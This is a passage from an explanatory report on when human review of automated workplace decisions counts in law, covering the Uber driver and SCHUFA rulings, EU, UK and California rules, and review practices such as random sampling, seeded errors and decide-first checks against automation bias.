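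Even when people do complain, the pattern can be hard to see. If a fault underpaid two people at each of 179 sites, and one in ten complained to local HR, then on average 145 sites would receive no complaints, 32 would receive one, and two would receive both. Almost every HR officer who received a complaint would see only one wrong payslip. A central office that received all 36 complaints could still miss the connection if it closed each one as soon as it had paid the missing money.

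Jones's complaint exposed the wider fault because Amazon eventually looked for the cause. Amazon might have found some of the wrongful dismissals without a complaint if it had checked each proposed dismissal for absence against its list of open and approved leave cases. That check would still have missed anyone whose paperwork never reached the list, and the Times reported that doctors' notes had vanished in Amazon's databases.

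## When a human review counts in law: the Uber drivers' case and the rules since

Amazon responded to a lawsuit over its attendance rules by saying that a dedicated team reviewed each request individually. Uber made a similar claim in a Dutch case and had to support it with evidence. Uber said its staff had investigated four drivers before closing their accounts for fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted this for the one driver Uber had interviewed. For the other three, it held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

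### Four closed accounts

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

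The case therefore depended on the word "solely", because Article 22 did not apply if a member of staff had really taken part in the decision.

According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. The software looked, for example, for drivers who repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time, which could indicate "cancellation fraud" (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

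Suppose a driver cancels six rides in an hour. The driver may be cheating, or may have a puncture and not know how to go offline. The trip data could look the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to ask the driver or find other evidence.

Uber's written process was stricter than many HR reviews, and the law firm De Clercq reports that the Amsterdam District Court accepted it as meaningful in 2021. The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers had followed the protocols. Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the Kraków risk team had spoken to between a fraud signal and the decision on whether to close their accounts.

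Uber's own documents also counted against it. Its privacy statement told users that it made automated decisions to deactivate people involved in fraud. Its messages to the three drivers were general and did not mention what the drivers had supposedly done. The fourth driver's message did describe the conduct, and Uber had interviewed that driver first, so the court found real human involvement plausible enough in that case.

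The court decided that Uber had failed to show a meaningful review of the three cases. It did not establish that nobody in Kraków had looked at them, so the ruling is poor evidence of how carefully the team usually worked and much better evidence of what an employer needs to be able to produce. The two courts heard about the same procedure but reached opposite results, and only the first accepted a written protocol as sufficient.

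A manager can interview an employee for ten minutes and then approve whatever the software proposed, so an interview does not prove that the decision was good. The ruling did not require an interview in every case. Records of drivers whom the team had cleared after examining their trips would also have been useful evidence, because they would have shown that a review could change the outcome.

### What the drivers won

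The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the decisions. According to the drivers' union ADCU, this had to include the factors Uber had considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had lost their work. Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court held that these concerns could not justify withholding everything.

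Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The interviewed driver got no such order because the court read the GDPR's right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). Under that reading, a driver may lose the right to learn how the software worked because a person took part in the decision, even if the software largely determined it. The driver may also need that information to find out how much the person contributed.

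Metikoš argues that the regulation's wording does not require this narrow reading. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Austrian reading is more useful for anyone trying to detect a nominal review, because employers can nearly always name someone who clicked a button.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations after a French human rights group filed a complaint in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority, explains that some deactivations involved no human: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

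Uber plans to appeal. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions and the other years in the case, which covers 2018 to 2022.

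The fine shows that temporary measures can count as significant decisions. An employer that lets software suspend warehouse staff without pay, and reviews only the dismissals that follow, should not assume the suspensions are exempt. The fine does not clarify what counts as a symbolic review, because the authority found no review at all in these cases.

### When a score is already the decision

A person can also sign a decision that somebody else's software has already settled. In 2018 a woman in Germany asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the poor score it had given her. SCHUFA described only the basics of its method and treated the rest as a business secret. It could also argue that it had made no decision, because banks decide whether to lend.

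Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, rejected that argument in March 2023. According to Biber, he reasoned that if a bank consistently relies on the score, its own refusal may be a formality. The applicant would then be stuck between a bank that does not know how the score was calculated and an agency that knows but has supposedly made no decision. The Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

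Recruitment often works this way. Suppose a testing company scores applicants out of 100, and an employer's recruiter rejects almost everyone below 60. The score may still fall under Article 22 even though the recruiter makes each rejection, and the testing company may have to justify its part in the decision.

The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a percentage would show little about how the recruiter decided. If 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants are rejected, the recruiter may never have opened their applications, or may have read them all and agreed with the scores. A log of which documents the recruiter opened would help distinguish these cases, but only roughly.

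Italian judges had already ruled on automated personnel decisions in the public sector. The education ministry used software to place newly hired teachers and handle transfer requests, and the software assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber reports that some teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany. In April 2019 Italy's highest administrative court required the ministry to explain the software's rules in terms that judges and citizens could understand. That September a lower court in Rome went further, holding that software could play only an "auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions.

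The demand for understandable rules is probably the more practical of the two, because a teacher who knows the rules can check one placement carefully, which an official responsible for thousands cannot do. The Rome court's principle keeps a person formally in charge but does not specify how that person would find the errors.

### Three hundred sanctions in three hours

In an invented example, a retailer's attendance software flags 300 employees for too many absences and recommends suspending each for one shift without pay. An HR clerk approves all 300 in a three-hour session, an average of 36 seconds each. Losing a shift's pay is probably a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, though an employer might dispute this.

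The table compares the session with conditions drawn from the Uber and SCHUFA rulings and from the European data protection authorities' guidelines. According to Metikoš, the guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Neither court presented these conditions as a complete test.

| What would support a meaningful review | The clerk's session |
|---|---|
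| Authority and competence to change the result | The clerk can reject a suspension, but must then write to a regional manager to justify it |
| Facts beyond the software's output | The screen shows the number of absences, while leave approvals are in another system |
| The employee's side of the story | Nobody contacted the employees |
| Evidence that the review could affect the outcome | The log contains 300 approvals and the time of each |
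| A result that the software has not already settled | The clerk has never rejected a proposal |

This review would be very hard to defend. The log might even weaken the retailer's defence, because an outsider could see from the times how little the clerk had time to read.

None of these rules sets a minimum time, so an average of 36 seconds per case does not by itself show whether the review counts. If the screen showed each absence beside the employee's approved leave, half a minute might be enough to notice a mismatch. The clerk might also spend ten seconds on each of 280 cases and 6 minutes 40 seconds on each of the other 20, which adds up to the same three hours. Those 20 employees may have had a real review, but it does not count for the other 280, because Article 22 protects each person separately. Pikamäe read the article as a general prohibition, and the Court agreed, so an employee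 does not have to object first.

Suppose that checking the leave system and reading any message from the employee takes six minutes per case. The 300 cases would then take 30 hours, ten times as long as the session, and cost £720 at £24 an hour. If 5 per cent of the suspensions are wrong and the clerk would catch 80 per cent of those, the longer review would prevent 12 wrongful suspensions. If each suspension would have lost an employee on £14 an hour one eight-hour shift, the review would save staff £1,344 in pay, so the checks would be worth making even without the law.

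The clerk did not choose the three hours, though. Someone else at the retailer decided how many cases to assign, where to keep the leave records and how much trouble a rejection would involve. Those decisions had already made the review nominal when the clerk began it.

### The rules compared

Several newer laws describe the reviewer in more detail than Article 22 does. They differ in which decisions they cover and when they take effect.

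| Law | Decisions it covers | The reviewer and their powers | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Someone with the authority and competence to change the result | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and some allocation of work | Trained, competent people with authority and support, who can disregard or reverse the output | From 2 December 2027 for these uses |
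| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated decisions about people who work through digital platforms | Trained staff who can override the system, with a person making any decision to suspend or dismiss | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A person who can intervene when the individual asks | Since February 2026 |
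| California's privacy regulations | Decisions on hiring, pay, work allocation, promotion and discipline in which technology replaces human judgement | Someone who can interpret the output, analyses other relevant information and can change the decision | From 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk employment systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), though many guides still give the old date of August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

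The amendments changed the date but left Articles 14 and 26 as they were. Article 14 mainly requires developers to build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it or stop it. Article 26 requires employers to assign overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 26*. The retailer's clerk has 36 seconds for each case, which may not count as the necessary support.

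Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. The definition Biber quotes includes both disregarding contrary evidence and failing to search thoroughly for other information, so it also covers complacency.

Naming automation bias in the law is a modest step, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. A developer could comply with the wording by adding a pop-up message and leave the clerk's workload unchanged, though a regulator would have grounds to object because Article 14 also requires effective oversight in general.

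The 2026 amendments also weakened a separate duty to educate staff about AI. Employers must now take measures to support staff's understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26 still prohibits an employer from assigning someone to oversee a high-risk hiring system without the necessary training.

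The Platform Work Directive deals most directly with what happened to the Uber drivers. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account. Workers can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, together with workers' representatives, how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect the people who work for them.

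The directive also protects staff who oversee the system from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. This matters because several professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment did not think it was their place to challenge company policy. A clerk who expects trouble for overriding the software is unlikely to do it, even with the formal power to do so.

The directive's rules on human oversight and review also cover self-employed platform workers. This matters for Uber drivers because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that they were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). But a directive generally binds companies only through national legislation, so a driver in a country that missed the December deadline cannot simply enforce it against a platform. The retailer is not a platform, so its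 300 employees would have to rely on other laws.

In the United Kingdom, the 2025 Act made it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. In most cases an organisation no longer needs one of the three grounds in the GDPR, provided it tells people about significant decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. In its guidance, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation and consider other factors, not routinely apply it.

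Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including health data. If the retailer's software used the reasons for absence and some employees had been ill, the looser British rules might not apply to decisions about those employees.

Under California's privacy regulations, a technology does not count as replacing human judgement if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The main duties then do not apply. These include telling people about the system beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. One exception allows an employer to offer an appeal to a qualified person instead of an opt-out.

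The clerk clearly fails the second condition and arguably the third. But this design gives employers a strong reason to claim their reviews are meaningful, and the person best able to disprove the claim may never learn that an automated system was involved. The regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $26 million in annual revenue.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what most of them require. Reviewers often fail to notice errors, override good advice as well as bad, and bring their own biases. A law that relies on them may do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. The agency and the software's maker can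 then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Much of the evidence from hiring supports Green, because people in both the Washington and the Joint Research Centre experiments failed to remove bias. The 2021 Uber ruling is close to the outcome Green fears, since the district court treated the existence of two reviewers and a protocol as a safeguard without evidence of what the reviewers had done.

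The appeal ruling supports the best reply. The law required Uber to account for its review. Uber could not, so the court ordered it to explain the decisions to the three drivers. Without that duty, it would have made no difference whether the people in Kraków had examined the cases. A duty can also force an employer to give somebody the power to stop a wrongful dismissal, which the HR representative in the Coddens lawsuit apparently lacked. It also lets employees find out who is responsible for the decision.

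This reply supports the duty as a way of holding employers to account, but it does not show that reviewers catch more errors. Uber might have passed the court's test by interviewing every driver, even if the interviewers approved everything the software proposed. None of the laws in the table requires an employer to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch.

Biber takes a position between the two. She calls human oversight crucial but holds that it cannot by itself justify either the system or its decisions. The organisation must first establish that using the system is lawful, necessary and proportionate. She also points out that a human reviewer could forgive a trivial mistake the affected person made on a form, while software might not.

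Green proposes a stricter remedy. Before adopting a system, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. German administrative law has a simpler rule and, as Biber notes, keeps automated systems out of official decisions that require discretion.

Green wrote about governments. A public vote on a retailer's attendance software is hard to imagine, but the demand for prior evidence would transfer well to companies. If the retailer had tested the clerk on 20 cases with known mistakes before relying on the review, it would have learned with fairly little effort that 36 seconds was too short. The objection is strongest against laws that are satisfied by the presence of a reviewer. It is much weaker where a court asks for proof, although employers can still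 prove more easily that someone took part in a decision than that they reviewed it well.

### Why ordinary payroll often falls outside

The AI Act would not cover most payroll software, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as the hospital's pay software with its fixed night premium. California's regulations exclude calculators and spreadsheets unless they replace human decision-making. Under Article 22 and the British Act, an employer could argue that multiplying hours by an agreed rate is not a significant decision about anyone, and £28 missing from a month's wages might be too small to count. The argument is weaker for large sums, and there is no general exemption for payroll to settle the question.

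The legal position changes when software is used to evaluate an employee, such as by withholding a bonus because it predicts poor reliability, rather than just to multiply 40 hours by £14. Similarly, the AI Act's high-risk rules cover software that gives the best shifts to people with particular traits or past behaviour, but probably not software that sets rotas by expected customer numbers.

The money at stake does not follow this division. Woolworths' managers and New Zealand's hospital staff lost far more through ordinary pay calculations than most people would lose through a suspended shift, and a law on automated decisions might not have required anyone to review those calculations. These employees had to rely on employment law, which makes the employer liable for the correct amount whether or not a person checked it. In Europe and Britain, data protection law also lets employees ask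 for their records and have inaccurate ones corrected. But an employee has to suspect an error before asking, and the porter with the old night premium had no reason to suspect one.

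## Review practices that keep human judgement active

The hospital cannot wait for a complaint about the old night premium. Several review practices could help it find such errors at a reasonable cost, but very little of the evidence for them comes from payroll offices, and much of it comes from X-ray screening, simulated industrial plants and online experiments. Some of the most useful practices have only arithmetic and past failures to support them.

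### Recalculating a random sample

An exception report can list only the kinds of error its designers expected. A random sample gives every payslip the same chance of being checked, so it can also reveal errors nobody expected. The payroll officer has to recalculate the pay from the contract, the current pay agreement and the record of hours. Recalculating it from the software's own rate table would have confirmed the porter's £140.

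If a share p of payslips is wrong, and an officer with detection rate d checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

The table gives this chance when 0.5 per cent of payslips are wrong.

| Payslips checked | Officer catches every error | Officer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 22% |
| 300 | 78% | 53% |
| 600 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 95% |

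By the rule of three, if n checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5 per cent of the time. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 600 payslips are checked and no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 0.5 per cent. If the officer checking them catches only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 1 per cent.

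The 30 clean payslips that led the hospital's officer to stop recalculating rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent.

Payroll errors often come in clusters, and a small random sample will usually find a large cluster. If a hospital employs 6,000 people and underpays 400 of them by applying an old night premium, one payslip in 15 is wrong. Recalculating 45 payslips at random would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. Each check takes 20 minutes and costs £8, so the sample costs £360, while the night staff lose £11,200 a month.

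Errors that affect only a few people are much harder to find by random sampling. If three people receive a certain allowance and the software gets it wrong for all of them, a random sample of 600 payslips has a 27 per cent chance of including any of the three. The officer should therefore also recalculate at least one payslip for every pay rule. Fixed-rule software treats identical cases identically, so one correct result is good evidence for similar cases but poor evidence for different ones, as New Zealand's holiday pay errors showed.

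*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect and does nothing for people outside the sample. These limits are serious for dismissals, so an employer should review every dismissal before it takes effect. They matter less for pay, because the hospital can add the missing £28 to next month's wages. The guidance also recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's result is uncertain, and covering different groups of people in the sample.

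### Seeded errors and why people miss rare ones

Checking a sample shows how many errors a reviewer found, and adding known ("seeded") errors to it helps estimate how many the reviewer missed. Suppose a manager places 20 seeded errors among real payslips and the reviewer catches 12, a detection rate of 60 per cent. If the reviewer also finds six real errors, there were probably about 10 (6 ÷ 0.6), of which the reviewer missed about four.

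Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. The reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent, so the six real errors found could be out of a total of anywhere from eight to 15. The calculation also holds only if seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants were much better at catching mistyped figures than at catching errors that required understanding the rules. An employer that seeds only typing mistakes will therefore badly overestimate how many outdated premiums its reviewers catch.

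Seeding may also improve detection, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* for tasks like looking for knives in luggage. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

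*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people can tell them from harmless items about as well as when targets are common, but want more evidence before they report one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported more extreme results, which may indicate publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one.

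Scanning a payroll list for odd figures is similar to these searches. An officer who instead recalculates pay has a figure to compare each time, and a mismatch is hard to overlook. Recalculation may therefore avoid much of the problem, though these experiments did not test it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have failed in the laboratory. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not remove the effect. A compulsory timer on the payroll approval screen therefore looks unpromising.

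Seeded targets worked better. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, mixing 50 seeded images into 250 real ones and giving feedback after each seeded image. The students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later version with 32 people and two possible targets, detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent. But when every seeded image contained the same target, people got no better at finding the other one. So seeding payroll with typing mistakes would probably do little to help a reviewer notice an outdated night-shift premium.

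The amount of seeding matters too. Seeding raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 per cent, and further tests suggested that it worked by making targets seem more common. Adding 20 seeded errors to 1,000 payslips with five real errors raises the error rate from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent. Reaching 25 per cent would take more than 300 seeded errors. At practical levels, seeding measures reviewers' performance more dependably than it improves it. If it does improve performance, the detection rate measured with seeds will overstate the rate in months without them.

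Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there was nothing there. An employer can avoid this by giving reviewers feedback only on the seeded cases.

### What airports learned from test images

Airport security has used seeded errors for years. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners who miss too many of these pictures must retrain.

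Tests with seeded errors are useful only if the errors look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images from a European airport. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay in plain view on a small purse. This included 65 per cent of images of loose items in trays and 8 per cent of images of bags. The airport's screeners normally caught 88 per cent of such test images, but screeners who learn to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. In payroll, a fake employee with a round-number salary and no tax code would have the same flaw. Real past errors copied into other employees' records make better tests.

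Test programmes also need someone to make sure they are running. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some American airports switched off the test images for long periods because the software did not work on new X-ray machines. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14 per cent of airports reported no results. The Transportation Security Administration had no process to check whether every airport had reported, and it did not analyse the results nationally. GAO later recorded that the agency had issued new procedures and begun sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data. An employer that replaces its payroll software could easily lose its seeding tool in the same way, just when it most needs to know what reviewers miss.

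In payroll, unlike at airports, a forgotten planted error could pay somebody £4,000 by mistake. The employer should plant errors in a copy of the payroll run, or block payment until a second person has confirmed that all of them are gone. It should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, so that they do not blame the software for them and stop trusting it, as Bainbridge feared.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

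Sampling and seeding suit work with a correct answer. Reviewing a warning letter or a job application takes judgement, and reviewers may accept the software's recommendation before forming their own view. One remedy is to make them record a decision before seeing the recommendation. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

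The best-known test is an online experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), reported in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, ask for the suggestion or wait for it. The table shows how well the 199 people whose results the researchers kept did at picking the ingredient.

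| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people with a forcing step were right on about 67 per cent of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72 per cent for people given only explanations. They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. The three kinds of forcing step did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two.

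Forcing steps significantly reduced over-reliance among people who enjoy demanding mental work, from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, but that drop could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they least liked and trusted, so an employer that asks its reviewers which screen they prefer may choose the wrong one.

Later results are mixed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people pause when they reported high trust in the AI improved their accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found forcing steps made automation bias worse. People may also avoid forcing steps. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting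 AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort in routine decisions.

An employer's stronger reason for having people decide first is to measure the software's influence. Suppose an absence program proposes 500 warning letters a year. For a random 50, the manager reads the file and records a decision before seeing the recommendation. If managers agree with the program 95 per cent of the time when they see its recommendation first, but only 70 per cent when they don't, the recommendation is changing many decisions. The employer can then examine the disagreements to find out who was right. The 95 per cent figure alone would not show the program's influence. The EU guidance mentions a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police accepted its ratings 95 per cent of the time, which could mean either that the ratings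 were good or that officers were inattentive.

### When explanations help

Explanations, which software companies often offer as the answer to over-reliance, do not always reduce it. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

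*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports contrary evidence from two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, on finding the shortest route through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which the researchers expected to make people think harder, reduced over-reliance, but full explanations reduced it more. Both tasks have answers that are fairly easy to check, so the result may fit the pattern in the five studies.

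If a payslip included the line "40 night hours × £14 × 25 per cent" and a link to the current agreement, a payroll officer could spot an outdated night premium in under a minute. A list of the factors behind an applicant's score of 62 is much less useful, because the recruiter still cannot quickly tell whether the score is right.

### Practising on failures and answering for accuracy

Instructions alone do not prevent automation bias, but experiencing a system's failures seems to work better than hearing about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people in a simulated process plant where an automated aid diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely. The EU guidance also recommends showing reviewers a sample of wrong recommendations and teaching them how to respond.

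The hospital could do this by having staff spend a morning reviewing ten old cases, some of them correct, without being told which. One case might involve the night premium, and another a warning letter sent to someone with approved leave. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, but the research on rare errors suggests that people adjust to what they see at work, so a short repeat every few months is probably safer than one long course.

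Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy can also help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes similar results from a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable verified more.

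What reviewers are held accountable for affects how carefully they check automated decisions. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but the EU guidance says many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A payroll team with a target for runs approved on time has a similar incentive to approve them without proper review.

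Money is a less certain motivator. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but target frequency had a stronger effect.

An employer should count false alarms as well as missed errors, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses no errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as failures. It would also be unfair to hold people responsible for errors they could not have seen. In the hospital's March payroll run, a threat of discipline would have made the person signing off more anxious, but the pay would still have been wrong.

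### Workload, second reviewers and questions

The retailer's clerk had three hours for 30 hours of reviews, a shortfall that training could not have fixed. The retailer could pay for more review time, improve the screen so that each case takes less time, or review 30 cases and hold the other suspensions until somebody can look at them. A workload limit forces managers to make that choice openly. Under the EU guidance, organisations should give reviewers enough time and make sure they can override the system without fearing consequences.

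A second reviewer is another common safeguard. If two people each catch 60 per cent of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 per cent. If they both miss the same errors, they still catch only 60 per cent, at twice the cost. The EU guidance distinguishes between having a second person check the first person's decision and having two people decide without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions are more likely to be independent, but most payroll sign-offs work in sequence, and a manager who sees an experienced officer's signature may look less closely.

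According to Becker and colleagues, laboratory studies of two people searching the same images have conflicting results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. An employer that can afford two independent reviewers for its most serious decisions therefore has no strong reason to replace them with inserted test cases.

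Rotating reviewers has less evidence behind it. The EU guidance includes it among principles drawn from political theory, on the grounds that people who oversee a system for a fixed term are less likely to become attached to the institution's interests. A newcomer may also question a figure that colleagues have stopped noticing. But rotation removes people who know the pay rules, so the old and new reviewers should overlap for at least one pay agreement.

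Override logs are easy to keep, but a count of overrides does not show whether the reviewer's decisions were better than the software's, as the example of the two supermarket managers showed. Organisations can make that comparison if the log also records what the software proposed, what the reviewer changed and why, and any later correction.

Managers can also ask people to explain what they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would get too little notice to cram and could not use AI to answer. If nobody understood an important part, the company would stop releasing anything that depended on it until somebody did. Failure should not lead to discipline, because the aim is to find gaps in understanding.

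Bodkin and colleagues have not tested the idea, but it would be easy to try in payroll. An internal auditor could ask the manager who approved the March run which pay rules had changed that month and how they would have noticed an outdated rate before approving the run. The hospital's manager could not have answered the second question, and a five-minute interview would have shown this. By the sampling formula, if a quarter of approvals lack real understanding, 17 random interviews have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, while a share of 5 per cent would require 90 interviews for the same chance.

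### Checks after a change, and complaints in groups

Random checks spread effort evenly over the year, but the risk is highest when the rules or the software change. The cases of Phoenix and the Australian supermarkets are a strong argument for checking at those times, although they are accounts of failures rather than controlled trials.

In a parallel run, an employer calculates the same pay period with the old and new systems and explains every difference before relying on the new one. Phoenix's cancelled pilot would have done this for one department. Suppose the hospital's two systems produce different results for 2 per cent of its 6,000 payslips. Investigating those 120 differences at 15 minutes each would take 30 hours. A parallel run is expensive mainly because staff must enter data twice and keep the old system running. It also cannot reveal an error that both systems share, such as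 when somebody copies an outdated night premium into the new software.

Rechecking after a change in law or contract covers that gap. The employer keeps a list of the dates when pay agreements, laws, contract types and software versions change, and names a person responsible for each. Before the first affected payroll run, that person recalculates at least one payslip for each changed rule, using the new text. For the hospital, one night worker's payslip would have been enough. The employer should also recheck when working patterns change without any new document, as when the supermarket managers' hours grew beyond what their salaries covered.

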